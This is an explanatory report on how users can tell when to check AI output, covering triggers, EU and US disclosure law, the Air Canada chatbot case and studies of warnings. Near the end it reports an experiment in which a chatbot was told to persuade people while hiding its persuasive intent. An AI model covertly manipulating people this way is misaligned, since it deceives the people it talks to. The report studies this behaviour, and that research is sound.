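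Even a weak check can be worthwhile if it is quick. Participants who opened a source spent about one minute longer on the question (2.11 minutes against 1.08). In the example above, a one-minute check that catches one error in six saves time overall if an error would lose the user more than about 21 minutes at the 5% rate, or 82 minutes at the 1% rate. These thresholds are close to those for the perfect five-minute check. But the quick check misses five of every six errors, so a user who must avoid mistakes needs a better check.

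### Why better systems seem to give more false alarms

In the example, the sign works equally well for both systems, appearing in 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones. If the system errs 5% of the time, a user who checks outputs with the sign finds an error about once in every three or four checks. If it errs 1% of the time, they find one in about thirteen and may conclude that the sign has stopped working. Parasuraman and Riley described the same problem with alarms for rare dangers.

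Whether the user should then ignore the trigger depends on how much time an error wastes. If it wastes 30 minutes, checking flagged outputs was worthwhile at the 5% rate but no longer is at 1%. If it wastes a working day, checking is still worthwhile at 1%, even though most checks will find nothing.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that users tend to drift towards relying too much on AI systems. Repeated good results can increase reliance faster than the system's reliability justifies, and severe failures may be too rare to correct it. They call the resulting gap "calibration debt". Their perspective paper does not measure the gap, but the gap could grow even if a user responds sensibly to experience. For example, someone who checks 13 flagged outputs and finds only one error has a reason to check less, but cannot tell from those checks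 how much harm the next error will do.

A provider that improves its system should therefore also revise the triggers. It could tell users to check only when an error would have serious consequences, or find a sign that appears less often in correct outputs. For 30% of flagged outputs to still be wrong after the error rate fell to 1%, the sign would have to appear in only about 2% of correct outputs instead of 10%.

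### Errors that show no sign

The example assumes that 80% of errors show the sign, but many fluently written errors may show no warning sign. One common test is to ask the same question again and see whether the answer changes, as The Markup did with New York's chatbot. This test misses errors that the system repeats.

In *The Detectability Gap* (2026), Darshan, Pranav A and colleagues asked four small language models each factual question three times. When asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, one model answered baseball all three times, though the correct answer is football. When all three answers to a question were wrong, at least two of them matched in 16% to 77% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. Larger models may repeat their errors more or less often.

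In an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and some became more confident when it gave the same answer several times. When participants repeated their tasks with prompts asking ChatGPT to explain or reconsider its answer, they gave the same final answer as before in 44 of 47 cases.

Looking for contradictions within a single response has a similar weakness, because many factual errors don't produce any, as *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) notes. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) adds that measuring a model's uncertainty will not reveal errors it makes consistently, and that finding them may require checking against outside knowledge. Getting the same answer again is therefore a poor reason to skip checking, though a changed answer is a good reason to check.

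More accurate models may also make errors that are harder to spot. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations from seven models helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones on mathematical and factual questions. The readers were other AI models. The most accurate models tended to score among the lowest on this test, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to identify.

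Training that rewards responses people prefer may be part of the cause. Zhu and colleagues followed one small model, Tulu 3.1 8B, through its training and looked at its wrong answers to school arithmetic problems, specifically those answers that had seemed right without an explanation. Reading the explanation exposed 71.7% of these errors before this stage of training and 60.2% after it. The researchers suggest that the training made the wrong explanations more fluent and so removed clues to the errors.

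Their evidence about human readers is more limited. Nineteen students judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the explanation. The explanations did not help these students, who could already solve many of the problems themselves, but explanations might help someone who could not.

### Signs in the user

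The way a person uses an answer may be a warning sign even when the answer looks faultless. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded people's mouse and keyboard activity while they worked with a chatbot that gave some false information. Blanchard and colleagues report that the study had 77 participants, who solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips. People who accepted more of the false information often copied whole paragraphs and kept returning to the chatbot's responses. Those who accepted less read the task carefully at the start and worked more independently once they had verified a response.

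These are correlations, and copying a correct paragraph is harmless. But a person can notice that they have pasted text they have not read, or that they could not explain the task without the chatbot's answer. Either could prompt them to reread the original task and do the next part themselves.

Kasneci and Kasneci point out that a system can pass tests of single exchanges and still fail over a longer session, as misleading context builds up. A system with memory may also store a mistake and later treat it as established knowledge, so starting a new session may not clear the error. Kasneci and Kasneci's diagram of risk rising over time is schematic and doesn't give a number of hours after which to stop. A provider could set a limit by testing how accuracy changes over long conversations.

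Distress and dependence are harder warning signs to use, because they can also keep the user from noticing the need to step in. Someone who feels unable to make a decision without a chatbot is not a good judge of whether they rely on it too much. A relative or colleague may see the problem first, so guidance about these signs should reach them too.

### Writing a trigger that people can use

A good trigger meets three criteria: the particular user can observe it, it seldom appears when the output is right, and it leads to one action. Dexcom's rule about symptoms does well on the first and third criteria. Patients can feel shaky without knowing how the sensor works, and they know to use the meter.

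The instructions for Stelo, a glucose sensor sold without a prescription, are vaguer. The warning sign is the same, a mismatch between readings and symptoms, but Stelo's *Safety Information* says that a meter "may be an option as needed" and that the user should consult their healthcare provider. The danger may be smaller because the maker tells people with problematic low blood sugar not to use Stelo, but a user who feels unwell still has to decide whether to test.

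PermitGuide's provider could apply the same tests to its own warnings:

| Vague warning | Usable trigger |
|---|---|
| Watch for inconsistent answers. | Before you pay a fee, ask about it again in a new chat. If the amount changes, call the business helpline. If it stays the same, it may still be wrong. |
| Verify important information. | If the link to a permit rule is missing or does not open, look up the permit on the city's website before you apply. |
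| Performance may change after updates. | If an update notice names your type of business, call the helpline before you act on any answer about permits. |
| Use your own judgement. | If a city inspector or an official letter contradicts PermitGuide, follow the inspector or letter and report the answer to the helpline. |

The provider would still have to test these triggers with shopkeepers. For example, if the fee PermitGuide gave changed only because it sometimes included tax, most shopkeepers who called the helpline would find no error. The provider could then reword the trigger or, better, make PermitGuide always state whether the fee includes tax.

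## What does the law require users to be told?

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general law that would require PermitGuide's provider to publish its boundary statement or its triggers, but both have rules for particular kinds of system. The most detailed are in the EU's AI Act and apply to two groups of systems that it classes as high-risk. The first group is systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as selecting job applicants, judging whether people can repay a loan and identifying people remotely by their faces. The second is AI in products that need an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as many medical devices. A chatbot that answers questions about permits would probably not be in either group.

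### Instructions for a high-risk system

The provider of a high-risk system must supply instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires these to be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and sets their minimum contents. The table compares those contents with the six parts of a boundary statement.

| Part of a boundary statement | Closest requirement in Article 13 |
|---|---|
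| Intended tasks | The system's intended purpose |
| Excluded tasks | Known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk |
| Conditions that reduce accuracy | Known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy |
| Accuracy by kind of case | The accuracy found in testing and, "when appropriate", performance for specific groups of people |
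| Last update | Changes that the provider had already planned when the system was first assessed |
| Outside the boundary | The human oversight measures, with no explicit duty to name an alternative |

The article covers intended tasks and conditions that reduce accuracy well, but it covers accuracy by kind of case less well. If PermitGuide were high-risk, its provider would have to disclose that it is less accurate when permits come from several departments, because that is a known circumstance. But the article does not clearly require the provider to disclose the separate success rates of 93 and 64 in 100, because they describe kinds of question rather than groups of people.

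The largest omission concerns updates. Instructions have to be correct, so a provider could hardly keep an old accuracy figure after a new version changed it. But nothing in the list requires the provider to say which cases got worse. In Bansal and colleagues' example, a doctor's updated tool began to err on elderly patients. That doctor could receive a revised manual with a higher overall accuracy figure and nothing to indicate that the tool's output for these patients now needed checking.

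Article 13 also requires the information to be "comprehensible to deployers", which for a hospital could mean its purchasing or technical staff. A nurse who uses the tool on a ward might never see the document.

### What overseers must be able to do

Article 14 concerns the people whom a deployer assigns to oversee the system. In the European Commission's consolidated text, the provider must deliver the system in such a way that overseers can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

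- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on output automatically or too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or reject or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state

The words "safe state" matter for a system that controls something physical. For instance, if an overseer halts the software that runs a city's traffic lights, the lights cannot just turn off.

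Awareness of automation bias is the most disputable item, because including it seems to assume that people who know about the bias can resist it. People can know that they tend to over-rely on a system without knowing which of its outputs are wrong. An overseer with 200 files to clear by the evening may also accept a doubtful recommendation because there is no time to investigate it. The organisation can then blame the overseer for missing an error they had little chance of catching.

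The opening paragraph of Article 14 also requires providers to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively. Where technically feasible, providers may have to build oversight measures into the system before selling it. For example, without relying on the loan officer to remember a lesson about bias, a lending tool could hide its recommendation until the officer has entered a provisional decision, or give no score for a type of applicant it hasn't been tested on.

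For remote biometric identification, the article also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. Suppose each of them would wrongly confirm 30% of false matches. If their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). If the same striking resemblance misled them both, the figure would be closer to 30%. EU or national law can waive the requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do serious harm to the person identified.

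The law therefore offers more than awareness, though this does not show that oversight will work. Providers must build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Where the risks seem to allow it, a provider could rely mostly on the deployer, for example by recommending training. The article also sets no minimum score, such as the share of planted errors that overseers must catch in a trial. "Effectively overseen" could require a lot or very little, depending on the technical standards and how strictly authorities interpret the phrase.

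### When a deployer must suspend a system

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to follow the instructions and choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as support. Overseers need authority because an override button is of little use to an employee whose manager forbids overrides.

The deployer must also monitor the system following the provider's instructions. Under the European Commission's text, it must suspend use if it has reason for concern that the system poses a risk, even when staff use it as instructed. It does not have to wait for proof or an injury. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

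Article 26 in effect sets an intervention trigger for a whole organisation, but it has no numerical threshold like the 20% gap in the hospital rule for glucose sensors. It could hardly have one, because it covers so many kinds of system. A provider could put one in the instructions, such as "suspend use if more than 3 of 50 sampled decisions are wrong". Otherwise, each deployer has to decide how many bad outputs are a reason for concern, and a busy one may put off deciding.

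Deployers must keep the automatic system logs they control for at least six months. These logs would let an investigator reconstruct what the system did before it was suspended. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to them.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

The duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation's stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

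Some systems will be exempt for longer. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an Annex III system that is on the market before the December 2027 date must meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. The exemption also covers later copies of the same system, so a provider that sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 could still be selling the unchanged tool to private employers in 2029 without Article 13 instructions. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Users of an unchanged system at least don't have to keep up with changes in where it stops being reliable, but they may never be told where that is.

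For regulated products, the European Parliament and Council also allow the Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements where sector law protects people equally well. These include Articles 13 and 14 but not Article 26. Industrial machinery has moved out of the Act's main regime. The Commission must write equivalents of the provider's requirements, including those on instructions and oversight, into the machinery rules by August 2028. It does not have to carry over the deployer's duty to suspend use, so a factory's duty to stop a faulty AI-controlled machine will have to come from other law, such as workplace safety rules.

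One addition applies when a company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, for example by adapting a general chatbot to rank job applicants. The original provider must then tell the company about the system's "known limitations and failure modes", unless the provider has clearly stated that the system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

The amendment also weakened the AI literacy duty in Article 4, which already applies and covers all AI systems used at work. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now "support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The stated reason was the burden on companies, especially small ones.

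Before the change, the European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers* advised that asking staff to read a system's instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient". The advice is still sensible, but it was an interpretation of a stricter duty than the current one. An employer that runs a general course on AI now has a better argument that it has complied, even if staff finish the course without knowing where the company's own tool fails.

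### Who receives the information

Under the AI Act, the provider informs the deployer, and the deployer trains and supports the people who oversee the system. Employees are at the end of this chain. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that employees who act under an organisation's instructions are not deployers. A freelancer who uses AI to earn money is a deployer, but not when using the same system for a private purpose.

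Article 2(10) of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts people who use AI in a purely personal activity from deployers' obligations. Requiring someone at home to keep logs and appoint an overseer would make little sense. But the Act gives the right to understandable instructions to deployers, so private users lose that right too.

A deployer that uses an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must tell them so. A loan applicant, for example, would learn that the bank used AI, but the notice need not include how often the system misjudges applicants like them.

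For ordinary chatbot users, the main protection is Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The European Commission interprets this exception narrowly and wants the notice to be clear and to appear at the start of the first interaction. Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

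According to the Commission, the notice helps people to "calibrate their trust in the content accordingly", but it can do so only crudely. Someone who thought a human expert was answering may become more careful after learning that it was a machine. But the notice is the same whether a chatbot is right 95% or 60% of the time, and it would appear beside both PermitGuide's good answers about permits and its bad ones about tips. Article 50 does not even require a general warning that the system can make mistakes.

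### Medical devices in the United States

American rules on medical devices are more helpful to private users because they depend on who will operate the device. A device sold without a prescription must carry directions that let a layperson use it safely and for its intended purpose, while the directions for a prescription device must serve a licensed practitioner. Dexcom's instruction to prick a finger when symptoms and sensor disagree is an example of this kind of direction. EU law on medical devices also requires instructions that the intended user can readily understand, so in both places a patient's best source of guidance is likely to be product law rather than AI law.

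The regulations don't specify what "adequate directions" means for a device that contains AI. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) proposes an answer, but it is a draft and its recommendations are not binding. King & Spalding's *FDA releases draft guidance on submission recommendations for AI-enabled device software functions* lists 14 kinds of information that the draft recommends for labels, written at a reading level that suits the user. They include the data used to develop the model, its performance, "all known limitations" and information for patients and caregivers. Taken literally, "all known limitations" is broader than anything in Article 13, though a long list could make it hard to find the two or three limitations that matter to a particular patient.

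In the draft, the FDA also suggests building this information into the whole interface, for example through on-screen messages and alerts, so that users have it "at the right time and in the right location". If users must regularly recalibrate a device, the manufacturer should explain to the agency, before the device reaches the market, how users can recognise that they need to step in and recalibrate it.

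In October 2026, 21 months after publishing the draft, the FDA made finalising it a priority for the coming fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even the final version would be guidance, not a regulation. The agency can, however, set binding conditions, called special controls, for one type of device at a time, and these can cover labelling. In June 2026, it published an order that formally places a type of AI software for measuring features in medical images under such controls.

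The FDA plans to draft guidance on medical devices that use generative AI, and in August 2026 it issued a discussion paper asking for comments. A general-purpose chatbot usually falls outside the device rules if its maker does not present it as a tool for diagnosis or treatment, even though people ask it about their symptoms.

### Reminders from companion chatbots

California and New York regulate chatbots that act as friends or partners. California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026 and New York's law in November 2025. Both exclude ordinary customer-service bots. The table shows their main terms as enacted.

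| | California, SB 243 | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who must get periodic reminders | Users whom the operator knows to be minors | All users |
| When | At least every three hours of continuing use | At the start, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours of continuing use |
| What the reminder must convey | The chatbot is AI and not human, and the user should take a break | The user is not communicating with a human |
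| Response to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | A protocol that includes referral to crisis services | A protocol that includes referral to crisis services |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

In California, operators must also notify adults that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. They must disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

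The reminders go further than Article 50 because they recur, and California's also prompts users to act. But they appear at fixed intervals, whatever is happening in the conversation. A teenager who becomes distressed after 20 minutes will not see one until three hours have passed, and someone three hours into a harmless story will be interrupted. They also don't identify topics on which the chatbot gives bad advice. Whether people act on such reminders is a question for experiments.

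The self-harm protocols are closer to an intervention trigger, since a sign in the conversation sets off a specific response. The operator's software has to recognise the sign, which suits users who may be unable to step back. But if the software misses what the user meant, the protection fails without warning.

### What a chatbot's operator remains liable for

Even when no statute requires a provider or deployer to describe a chatbot's limits, a user who loses money may have a claim under general law. A well-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024.

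After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt consulted the chatbot on Air Canada's website. It answered that a customer could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days after the ticket was issued, even after travelling. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and later applied. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to the page stating this policy.

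Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the company was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so it was liable for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

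Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by following the link. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another, or know that one was more reliable. Under this reasoning, unlike under many safety guidelines, the operator is responsible for finding the contradiction. The same reasoning would apply fairly strongly to a city that published correct rules about tips on one page while its chatbot gave wrong ones on another.

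The ruling does not bind other courts, and it concerned a company's own chatbot describing that company's policy. A general-purpose chatbot that misstated Air Canada's rules would raise different questions about who owed the customer a duty of care. The airline referred to its contract terms but did not supply the relevant part, so the decision does not settle whether a clear disclaimer would have protected it. Users also cannot always pass responsibility to the operator. Courts have sanctioned lawyers who filed documents citing cases that a chatbot had invented.

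Liability also applies only after the harm is done. Moffatt discovered the error because the airline refused a refund, and had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. If a chatbot had wrongly told a customer that no discount existed, the customer would probably have paid the full fare and never known they had a claim. Because awards are a few hundred dollars and many errors go unnoticed, an operator may find it cheaper to compensate the occasional claimant than to test its chatbot and publish the results.

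## Do general warnings change what people do?

An operator that does not test its chatbot can still post a general warning, a fixed statement that the system can make mistakes. ChatGPT's version reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." A general warning takes almost no work to post and never needs updating. But the same warning appears beside right and wrong answers, so it can help only by making users more careful overall.

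### What has to happen for a warning to work

A warning changes a decision only if the user notices it, understands it, believes it and acts on it. Even then, a general warning only makes the user doubt the output, and they still have to find the error. Much of the older evidence on these steps comes from computer security, especially from browser warnings about dangerous pages.

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reviews several laboratory studies in which people failed to notice security indicators or read warnings. In one, eye tracking showed that none of 16 people browsing normally looked at the padlock icon that marks a secure connection. In another, 15 of 22 people quickly clicked past a pop-up about a site's security certificate without reading it, and only one person could later tell the researchers what was in it. People also have reason to doubt certificate warnings,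 many of which are false alarms because a browser usually cannot distinguish an attack from a badly configured website.

Warnings that interrupt people work better than passive ones. Egelman and colleagues sent 60 people fake shopping emails that led to phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. The attack fooled 90% of those who saw Internet Explorer's passive warning, 45% of those who saw its interrupting warning, and nobody who saw Firefox's interrupting warning.

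Akhawe and Felt then measured what people did outside the laboratory, using records of more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox in 2013. Users continued past only 9% to 23% of phishing and malware warnings. They continued past 33% of certificate warnings in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. Firefox required three clicks to continue and by default remembered the user's choice for that site. Chrome required one click and repeated the warning on every visit. Either difference could explain part of the gap. Some users who continued may have correctly judged the warning a false alarm.

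These figures show that many people heed a well-designed warning, but a chatbot's general warning lacks most of what made the browser warnings work. A browser warning appears because of something about the specific page, blocks that page until the user responds, and offers an obvious safe action, which is to leave. The warning under a chatbot's text box is always there, requires no response, and leaves the user to decide which information is important and where to check it.

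### How repetition weakens a warning

People also pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues) reports that, in brain scans, activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a security warning.

People who pay less attention to a familiar warning may still obey it, since they may recognise it and comply without rereading it. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues tested this in a three-week field experiment, reported in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. Participants downloaded and evaluated three phone apps each weekday. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do. Some apps asked for alarming permissions, which the researchers had invented, and participants could protect themselves by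 cancelling the installation.

At the start, participants rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55%, while those whose warning kept changing in appearance rejected 76%.

The decline was gradual. In the researchers' statistical model, each warning in the fixed design lowered the odds of rejecting a risky app by about 2.7%. Participants saw about 71 warnings on average, which would reduce the odds to roughly 15% of their starting value (e^(−0.027 × 71) ≈ 0.15). From a starting rejection rate of 87%, the odds would fall from about 6.7 to 1 to about 1 to 1, or a rejection rate of 50%, close to the observed 55%. A day or more without warnings restored some of the response.

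Fading attention probably explains at least part of the decline. Some participants may have kept noticing the warning but concluded that it was a false alarm, because nothing bad happened when they installed risky apps. Vance and colleagues point out that nothing bad happened to either group, yet the group with the changing design remained more cautious.

Chatbot users have two reasons to ignore a warning. They see it constantly. Someone who asks ten questions a day would see it 71 times in just over a week. Ignoring it also usually does them no harm, because most answers to everyday questions are right.

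### Do people take less bad advice after a warning?

The most direct test of ChatGPT's own wording found no effect. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year medical students three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. Students chose one, read feedback attributed to ChatGPT explaining why the other was correct, and could then change their answer. A randomly chosen group also saw the warning, prominently displayed.

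Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it. The odds ratio was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59), where 1 would mean no difference. From a baseline of 15.3%, that interval covers anything from a drop to about 8% of cases to a rise to about 32%. The trial gives no sign that the warning worked, but it could have missed an effect large enough to matter, so the word "fail" in its title is stronger than the results support.

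The result is also limited because the students rarely followed ChatGPT's advice. Even without a warning, they kept their own diagnosis about 85% of the time, so a warning could not have reduced their reliance by much. Kıyak and colleagues make the same point using weight of advice, a measure that is 0 for someone who ignores advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. Their students averaged 0.15, compared with 0.30 in earlier research on advice. The comparison is rough because a student choosing between two diagnoses cannot move partway towards the advice, as someone estimating a number can.

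The researchers had also written each case to fit both diagnoses, so a student who switched was not clearly wrong. The trial therefore could not show whether the warning helped students tell good advice from bad. The warning may have made them think more. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who did not, though the difference could be due to chance (p = .059).

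A second experiment avoided both problems, because participants followed the advice often and some of it was clearly wrong. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested 400 people in the United States. Each answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers deliberately made much of the advice wrong. For one group, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify the information and adapt it to the problem, since the system might lack the full context. A control group saw the same advice without the reminder.

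Bo and colleagues analysed only the answers where participants had initially disagreed with the advice, because otherwise there was no choice between the two. They called advice correct to follow if it would improve the participant's answer. Their main measure compares how often people followed such helpful advice with how often they followed unhelpful advice:

appropriate-reliance ratio = share of helpful advice followed ÷ share of unhelpful advice followed

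A ratio of 1 means people follow advice equally often whether or not it helps them, and a higher ratio means they are better at telling helpful advice from unhelpful advice. The researchers also reported the ratio's two components separately. "Relative LLM reliance" is the share of helpful advice that people follow, and "relative self-reliance" is the share of unhelpful advice that they reject.

For the jars, participants could move part of the way towards the advice, so the researchers calculated the results using three definitions of following it.

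| Task and what counts as following | Helpful and unhelpful advice followed, no disclaimer | Helpful and unhelpful advice followed, with disclaimer | Change in ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: switching to the advised answer | 66% and 56% | 71% and 44% | 1.17 to 1.62 | .04 |
| Jars: moving towards the advice at all | 91% and 85% | 91% and 78% | 1.07 to 1.17 | .2 |
| Jars: moving more than halfway | 80% and 61% | 74% and 53% | 1.32 to 1.38 | .4 |
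| Jars: adopting almost all of the advice | 47% and 32% | 39% and 21% | 1.45 to 1.91 | .2 |

On the logic questions, people who saw the disclaimer followed less of the unhelpful advice and slightly more of the helpful advice. Only this group gained less confidence from following unhelpful advice than from following helpful advice. For the jars, no increase in the ratio was statistically significant.

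The last row also shows a weakness of the ratio, which can improve simply because people dismiss more advice. The ratio rose to 1.91 with the disclaimer even though people adopted less of the helpful advice. Someone who follows 10% of helpful advice and 5% of unhelpful advice scores 2.0, while someone who follows 90% and 50% scores only 1.8 despite benefiting from nine times as much helpful advice.

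The positive result on the logic questions is also uncertain. It comes from two questions, and the researchers compared three interventions with the control group on four ratios each. If none of the interventions worked, an average of 0.6 of those 12 comparisons would still have p-values below .05, so one such result is not surprising. The disclaimer also did not significantly change how many questions people answered correctly in the end. One reason may be that the study counted participants as over-relying when they swapped one wrong answer for another, even though the swap did not affect their score.

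Even so, this is the best evidence for a general warning, and people who read only summaries may miss it. Bo and colleagues write in their abstract that the interventions "generally fail to improve appropriate reliance". Blanchard and colleagues repeat this in their 2026 review and describe the experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. The abstract's statement is fair for the three interventions taken together, but it leaves out that the simplest one, a fixed sentence, improved behaviour on one of the two tasks.

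### New warnings and familiar ones

Bo and colleagues' participants saw the disclaimer four times, and the typical participant finished in under ten minutes. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would keep responding to a warning once it is no longer new. In the app experiment, participants were rejecting far fewer risky apps at the seventieth exposure than at the start. Bo and colleagues expect disclaimers to work best for new users and in short or occasional interactions, such as a student's occasional use of a tutoring chatbot.

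Single-session studies can also err in the other direction. The medical students saw a sentence that ChatGPT displays to its users, so many had probably read it, or stopped reading it, long before the trial. Bo and colleagues' participants saw a newly written sentence attached to the advice itself. Familiarity could therefore explain part of the difference between the two results, but so could the wording, the tasks, or the students' existing reluctance to follow ChatGPT. Neither experiment can separate these causes.

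A provider could test this in a longer study by randomly giving new users different warnings, or none, and recording over several weeks how often they checked answers and how often they acted on wrong ones. One warning could change its appearance, as in the app experiment. People in that experiment could see from the list of permissions which apps were risky. A general chatbot warning doesn't tell users which answers to check, even if its colour changes, so noticing it again may help them less.

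### Doubting AI without rejecting the error

Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) found that general distrust of AI need not protect people from a particular false claim. Their paper, *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, reports two experiments with 1,223 people in the United States. Most participants read a misleading article, written with ChatGPT, that argued for trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. A control group read a text that was not misleading. Participants then rated how much they agreed with statements about the economy and how much they trusted information from AI.

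In the first experiment, some participants saw ChatGPT's standard warning about mistakes after they read the article. The warning did not significantly change their trust in AI or their agreement with the article's claims. Others read a 174-word explanation before the article of how AI systems can reproduce human biases and invent facts. Psychologists call this kind of advance warning an inoculation. The explanation lowered trust in AI, but the article still influenced these readers about as much as it influenced people who hadn't read the explanation.

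The second experiment used a longer, 301-word inoculation, which included a warning that AI can invent experts, statistics and studies. The misleading article contained such inventions, including a made-up professor, conference and 30% rise in innovation. The inoculation again reduced trust in AI without significantly reducing the article's influence.

A 77-word correction shown after the misleading article did reduce the article's influence on readers' views. The correction stated that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it summarised the main criticisms of the theory. The views of readers who received both the inoculation and the correction were statistically indistinguishable from those of people who had never read the article.

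Spearing and colleagues suggest that inoculated readers may have distrusted the source but lacked the knowledge to see what was wrong with its arguments. A shopkeeper who did not know the city's rule on tips would be in the same position.

The inoculation may still have had some effect against the article. In the second experiment it reduced the article's influence slightly, but not significantly (p = .071), and the difference between the inoculation and the correction was not significant either. Groups of about 100 people may have been too small to detect a modest effect. A correction also cannot replace a warning in daily use, because someone has to find the error first, and a provider that knew an answer was wrong could fix the answer instead.

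### What the experiments did not measure

In their 2026 review, Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt but show the "weakest and most mixed effects" in the studies they examined. The only studies of general warnings in the review's main table are the three experiments described above, so this conclusion adds no independent evidence. The results of those experiments are indeed mixed. The medical students' trial was inconclusive, the experiment with logic questions had a tentative positive result, and ChatGPT's warning had no detectable effect on readers of the misleading article.

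Blanchard and colleagues also complain that researchers seldom measure the steps between a warning and a decision. All 18 studies in their table examined reliance, but only six examined whether people checked and only two whether they doubted. If a warning changes nothing, researchers who record only the final decision cannot tell whether people overlooked it, noticed it but saw no reason to check, or checked and missed the error. Each failure has a different remedy. A more prominent notice might help people who overlooked the warning, but it would not help those who checked in the wrong place.

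The gap matters especially for warnings whose main advice is to check. Bo and colleagues asked participants not to consult outside sources, to keep the measurements clean. Participants therefore saw a disclaimer urging them to verify advice that they could only reread and think about. The disclaimer might have helped more if they had been able to use a rule book or a search engine, but it might also have made no difference, since people often don't check even when checking is easy.

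Organisations may also weaken their own warnings. Blanchard and colleagues point out that an organisation may post a disclaimer while promoting its system as reliable or already vetted, which invites users to treat the answers as checked. They cite no study of how the two messages interact. A deployer could test this by showing some users the warning with its usual promotional text and others the warning alone.

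### Being told that a chatbot is not human

Some notices disclose that a system is an AI but not how often it errs. The EU's AI Act requires chatbots to be recognisable as AI, and New York requires companion chatbots to remind users of this during long conversations. People can see and understand such a notice and still behave as before, because they already know they are talking to an AI.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found this in an experiment with 1,500 British adults. Each participant discussed a policy with a chatbot instructed to argue for it using facts and evidence, and to hide that it was trying to persuade them. One group saw no notice. A second saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before the conversation and a banner throughout it. A third also saw the chatbot's instructions.

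| Notice | Average rise in support for the policy, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% recalled it afterwards, so inattention does not explain why it failed. But at least 98% of people in every group, including the one without a label, knew they had been talking to an AI chatbot. Participants learned something new from the instructions, which halved the effect.

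Although the warning made the chatbot less persuasive, it may not have improved people's judgement. The chatbot may have made sound arguments as well as poor ones, and the experiment did not measure whether people discounted the right ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that the effect may fade as people get used to such notices. They chose policies on which chatbots had already proved persuasive, so the figures do not apply to every topic.

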